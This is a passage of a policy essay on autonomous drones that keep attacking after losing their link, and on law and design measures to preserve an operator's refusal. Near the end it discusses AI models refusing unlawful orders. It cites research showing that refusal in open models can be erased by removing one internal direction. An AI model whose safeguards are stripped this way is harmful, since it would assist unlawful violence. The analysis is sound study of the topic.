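Many African governments depend on foreign suppliers. Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* that about 19 African countries have acquired drones with varying degrees of autonomy over the past two decades. They think such weapons could reduce military casualties and make operations more precise, but could also damage human rights and democracy. They also note that many African governments oppose developing autonomous weapons.

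In *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, the Institute for Security Studies expects these weapons to reach the continent anyway, because several of Africa's main arms suppliers are developing them. Turkey controls almost two-thirds of the world market for armed drones. China's state arms company Norinco already works with governments including those of Mali and Burkina Faso, and a 2025 agreement reportedly requires it to set up arms factories in Nigeria. The institute also cites an estimate that conventional drones killed nearly 1,000 civilians in 50 incidents in Africa between November 2021 and November 2024.

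Export controls do not reliably stop these transfers. Foreign suppliers still send weapons, jet fuel and dual-use equipment to Myanmar's military, according to UN Geneva (2026), and Fortify Rights believes that some of the military's paramotors are assembled locally. The public may not find out what a government has bought. Oyewole and colleagues note that Libya's Kargu-2 drones became known only because UN experts were monitoring an arms embargo, and that similar purchases elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

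## How a chance to refuse could be kept

A drone usually comes with the lost-link program its manufacturer chose, so the most direct way to keep late refusal possible is to change that program. Law could require such a change, and some people hope that AI software could itself decline unlawful orders. Each remedy should ensure that an operator's refusal still counts when the link fails, and should be hard for a ruler who dislikes it to remove.

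### Breaking off by default

If a drone returns, lands or disarms itself whenever it loses its link, nobody can use a lost link to bring about a strike. This keeps the operator's chance to refuse, but it requires more drones under jamming. According to CSIS figures for Ukraine, a unit without autonomous guidance needs eight or nine drones to do what one or two could do with it. Fibre-optic cable avoids this problem at short range, but not at 150 kilometres.

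If the default is a software setting, a ruler could have technicians remove it from a whole fleet with one update. Designers could make this harder by building the default into the fuse, so that the charge stays armed only while the fuse receives a fresh coded message from the operator every few seconds. A drone that flew on without its link would then hit the truck without exploding. The United States has protected many of its nuclear weapons in a related way since the 1960s, with locks that prevent a warhead from detonating until someone enters a code.

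A ruler would need people to open each drone to replace such a fuse. That takes time, and any of those people could refuse or tell someone. But crews often fit the charges to small drones themselves, so a competent workshop could probably replace the fuses too, and they would mostly delay a determined ruler.

### Limits on time and area

A less restrictive rule would let a drone continue only if it was already close to its target. When the link failed, the software would estimate the time to impact and break off the strike if that time exceeded a set limit. The table shows what different limits would allow. Its last column assumes that events that would make an operator call off the strike happen at the target at random, at an invented rate of one an hour on average.

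| Longest flight allowed without contact | Distance at 100 km/h | Chance that the operator would now call it off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 140 metres | 0.1% |
| 20 seconds | 560 metres | 0.6% |
| 72 seconds | 2 kilometres | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 17 kilometres | 15% |
| 90 minutes | 150 kilometres | 78% |

If drones could continue an attack for only 20 seconds after losing their link, that would still cover the whole distance over which Ukraine's TFL-1 module takes over, so an army would keep much of the benefit of target-lock fallback while preventing few refusals. A defender who learned of the limit would know how far out the drones had to lose contact to make them turn back, and could use stronger jammers to block the link at that distance. In open air, quadrupling a jammer's power can nearly double the distance at which it blocks a link.

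A limit on area does less to preserve the operator's chance to refuse. It keeps a searching drone out of the next village, but nobody can call off an attack inside the permitted area once the link has gone. The drone must also be able to determine its position, which is difficult if the enemy is blocking or faking satellite signals. A time limit needs only a clock, so it is more reliable under jamming.

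A ruler could raise either limit by changing a number. The drone's battery sets a firmer limit, because a software update can't make a drone with ten minutes of power search for ninety.

### Radars and other military objects

Designers could also restrict fallback autonomy to targets that are unlikely to become civilian during the flight. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a bus that soldiers have borrowed, which may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon arrives.

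This rule gives up the chance to refuse after the link fails in cases where an operator would be least likely to need it. Under jamming, an army's drones could no longer attack ordinary supply trucks on their own, and such trucks are a major target for Ukraine's middle-strike drones. The army could make up part of that loss if the rule allowed drones to attack military jammers, as some air-to-air missiles already can by homing in on the jamming signal. Destroying the jammer would restore the link for later drones. But a drone attacking a jammer on the roof of an apartment block would endanger the people living below.

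How easily a ruler could remove the restriction depends on the drone's sensors. A weapon that can only detect radar signals cannot find a crowd, whatever software it runs, so the ruler would have to build or buy a different weapon. If the drone has a camera and a list of vehicles it may attack, the ruler would only have to add targets to the list.

### Separating the link from the launch

A superior who can both order a strike and switch off the link can use a weapon's fallback autonomy to override a pilot who refuses. An army could prevent this by giving control of the network to a communications unit outside the chain of command for the attack. That unit could require two people to agree before shutting down a link during a mission, and record who agreed.

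Separating the two units would preserve operators' chance to refuse if their own side cut the link deliberately, but not if an enemy jammed it. Crews could also lose drones, because they have to change frequencies and relays quickly when jammed and might have to wait for another unit's help. A ruler could undo the separation by putting one loyal officer in charge of both units. More people would notice that reorganisation than a changed software setting, but it would be no harder to order.

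A drone could use its own radio to distinguish jamming, which fills a frequency with noise, from a switched-off transmitter, which leaves it quiet. If the drone continued only when it detected noise, a reluctant crew could still stop an attack by switching off its transmitter. However, the drone would also break off whenever a hill blocked the signal, which often happens in the final dive. A superior with a jammer could also make the drone continue after the crew had switched off the transmitter.

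Armies have little reason to adopt the more expensive of these measures if their enemies don't, so supporters of the measures often look to international law.

### What the UN text requires of people

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, its expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report containing elements for a possible future agreement. The report is the closest governments have come to a common position, though it creates no new legal obligations.

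According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report covers any weapon "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without a human operator intervening. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the weapon's capability matters, not its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a drone that a pilot normally steers would still count if it could search for targets after losing its link. The chair distinguished between a category of targets, from which the weapon chooses, and a specific group that people have chosen themselves. Target-lock fallback therefore probably falls outside the definition, as it does under the American and ICRC definitions.

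Governments argued at length about when a person must be in control. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September, delegations were debating wording that would require people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a weapon's operation. Taken strictly, this would rule out fallback autonomy, because an operator without a link cannot act on a change of mind.

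Singapore objected that this implied constant control and would be impossible in air defence, where a person may have only seconds to react. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records several similar positions. Canada wanted to allow control before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Israel said that people could exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its mission plan and the decision to activate it. Even the ICRC said that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

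Singapore's example is a good reason not to require constant control of every weapon, but a much weaker reason to exempt a drone that flies for ninety minutes towards a truck, because an operator with a link would have plenty of time to intervene.

The delegations settled on the wording "control and human judgment". Israel preferred it to "human judgment and control", which it thought suggested continuous control of the weapon. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct control and allows autonomous functions within limits a person has approved beforehand. A lost-link program that someone set before launch seems to fit that description.

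The text does not appear to deal with lost links directly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, does not mention them, and neither do the accounts of the adopted version by its chair, EJIL: Talk! and Human Rights Watch. The draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate autonomous weapons in good time "and/or" that the weapons could destroy or disable themselves. A weapon that has lost its link arguably breaks a requirement that people be able to deactivate it, but under the draft's wording, a timer that destroyed the drone after two hours might have been enough.

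Other changes would make the text less useful for protecting refusal. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the final version removed references to design and development, although designers usually choose what a drone does without its link. The final version also narrowed the text from all international law to the laws of war, which do not govern police facing a protest. Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged delegates to keep a provision that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission limits. Such a rule would help against software that changes its own targets, but it would not stop a ruler from ordering a person to change them.

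### The November 2026 review conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the CCW's review conference would open negotiations based on these elements. By September, 76 states favoured negotiating, 70 of them members of the convention. At the conference in Geneva, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

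At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording too. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

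The members therefore did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They told the expert group to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. According to JURIST, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia had also said at a preparatory meeting in September that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

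Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most governments argued that the existing laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

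Russia is right that existing law applies, including the duty to call off unlawful strikes where possible. But that law does not settle whether a manufacturer may build a weapon that nobody can call off once its link is jammed, so governments can keep giving different answers.

Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in a separate treaty, without Russia, China or the United States. A separate treaty avoids a veto, but the countries most likely to build the weapons may not join.

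Countries can leave a treaty after joining it. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all democracies, have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ruler who wanted to use autonomous weapons at home could also leave a treaty that restricted them, or stay in it and break it. Such a treaty could still make the weapons harder to buy and give officers a legal reason to refuse to use them.

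### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a future agreement to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, as well as those with a target profile that represents people. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, renewed the call for a specific prohibition.

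The organisation finds it hard to imagine such weapons being used in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful killing, because software would have to recognise civilians, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also sees a risk that police and other security forces would use these weapons, probably in breach of human rights law. It warns that governments or armed groups could acquire or modify them to commit crimes, as they have with other weapons.

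The ban would prohibit software from choosing people to attack, with or without a link. This would rule out the kind of target-search fallback that a ruler might most want to use against a crowd, but it would not restore a pilot's control after the link failed. A pilot could still mark a person before losing contact, or a crew could send a drone to the coordinates of a public square. The ban would not clearly protect a family in a pickup truck, because the software would be looking for trucks. The ICRC's separate proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature would cover that case.

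Under the ban, an army facing an infantry assault would be at a real disadvantage if jamming cut its searching drones off from their pilots, because the drones could not then attack the soldiers. The ban could also be difficult to verify, because the camera and processor that recognise a tank can usually recognise a person if the software is trained on different data. A ruler with a stock of legal tank-hunting drones might therefore need only a small engineering team to make them attack people.

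### Whether the machine could refuse

If a weapon acts without a person, its software might refuse some of the orders an operator could have refused. Forethought recommends that AI developers write rules requiring their systems to follow the law and not assist coups, and have several independent groups test whether the systems comply. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to ensure that nobody directs enough of it to seize power alone.

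Anthropic has published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude AI models to behave. The January 2026 version points out that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that replacing these helpers with AI could remove a check. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a power grab needs. Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

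Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse openly, without deceiving or sabotaging the people it works for, and not to resist if the company retrains it or shuts it down. A model that followed these rules could not pretend that a battery was flat, as a pilot can. These rules are reasonable, because a weapon that secretly disobeyed lawful orders would be dangerous too. But a commander would find out about an open refusal at once and could switch to another system, as the Air Force did when Rynearson refused.

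The small chip that guides a drone through its last 500 metres also cannot make this kind of refusal. It matches camera images and steers, and has no information about who gave the order or whether a court would consider it lawful. A large AI model might weigh such things, but it needs much more computing power than a small attack drone carries. If the model runs on a computer at headquarters, the drone can reach it only over the link, so the model cannot refuse anything after the link fails.

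Better chips may eventually let capable models run on board the weapon. Such a model would still depend on its camera and on what its commanders had told it. A ruler could describe protesters as armed insurgents, and an enemy could learn which disguises make the model hold its fire. A simpler rule, such as breaking off the attack if a person comes within 20 metres of the marked truck, might protect the family more reliably. It would also protect enemy soldiers standing beside their truck, so an army might not accept it.

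For now, large models are more likely to have a chance to refuse before launch. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites reports that American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in operations in Iran. A model's refusal to plan an unlawful attack would be useful, as an officer's refusal at headquarters can be, but it would not be late refusal.

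Whoever controls the software can also remove the refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that they could make 13 openly available chat models stop refusing harmful requests, without retraining them, by erasing one pattern in each model's internal activity. A government with its own copy of a model could try the same thing, or train a new one that never refuses.

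Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It argues that some are harder for a leader to remove alone, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces by technical means. The supplier can enforce those terms only if it keeps some control over the model after selling it to the government.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has treated that kind of control as a security risk. Anthropic refused to license Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CIGI, the objection to weapons would last only until the models were good enough. The Pentagon would not accept any such restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can cut a company off from military contractors.

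The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Its officials argued that laws and elected leaders should set the limits on military force, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. They also worried that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a conflict if the company disapproved of the military's use of it.

These are serious reasons. Commanders who plan an operation around software need to know it will work, and company executives don't answer to voters. Suppliers do sometimes refuse. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had turned down a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Someone who admired that decision might feel differently if a supplier cut off an army defending a city.

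Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Because the two designations rest on different laws, the rulings conflict more in their view of the government's conduct than in their legal effect. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

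The dispute shows how hard it is to keep a supplier's refusal in place when a government objects, though it does not show that the government wanted to give unlawful orders. A lawful government that needs dependable weapons can use the same argument against the refusal as a ruler who wants obedient ones, and a court may struggle to tell them apart in advance. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy from a company that asks for fewer restrictions, and the guidance chips in small attack drones do not run Claude.
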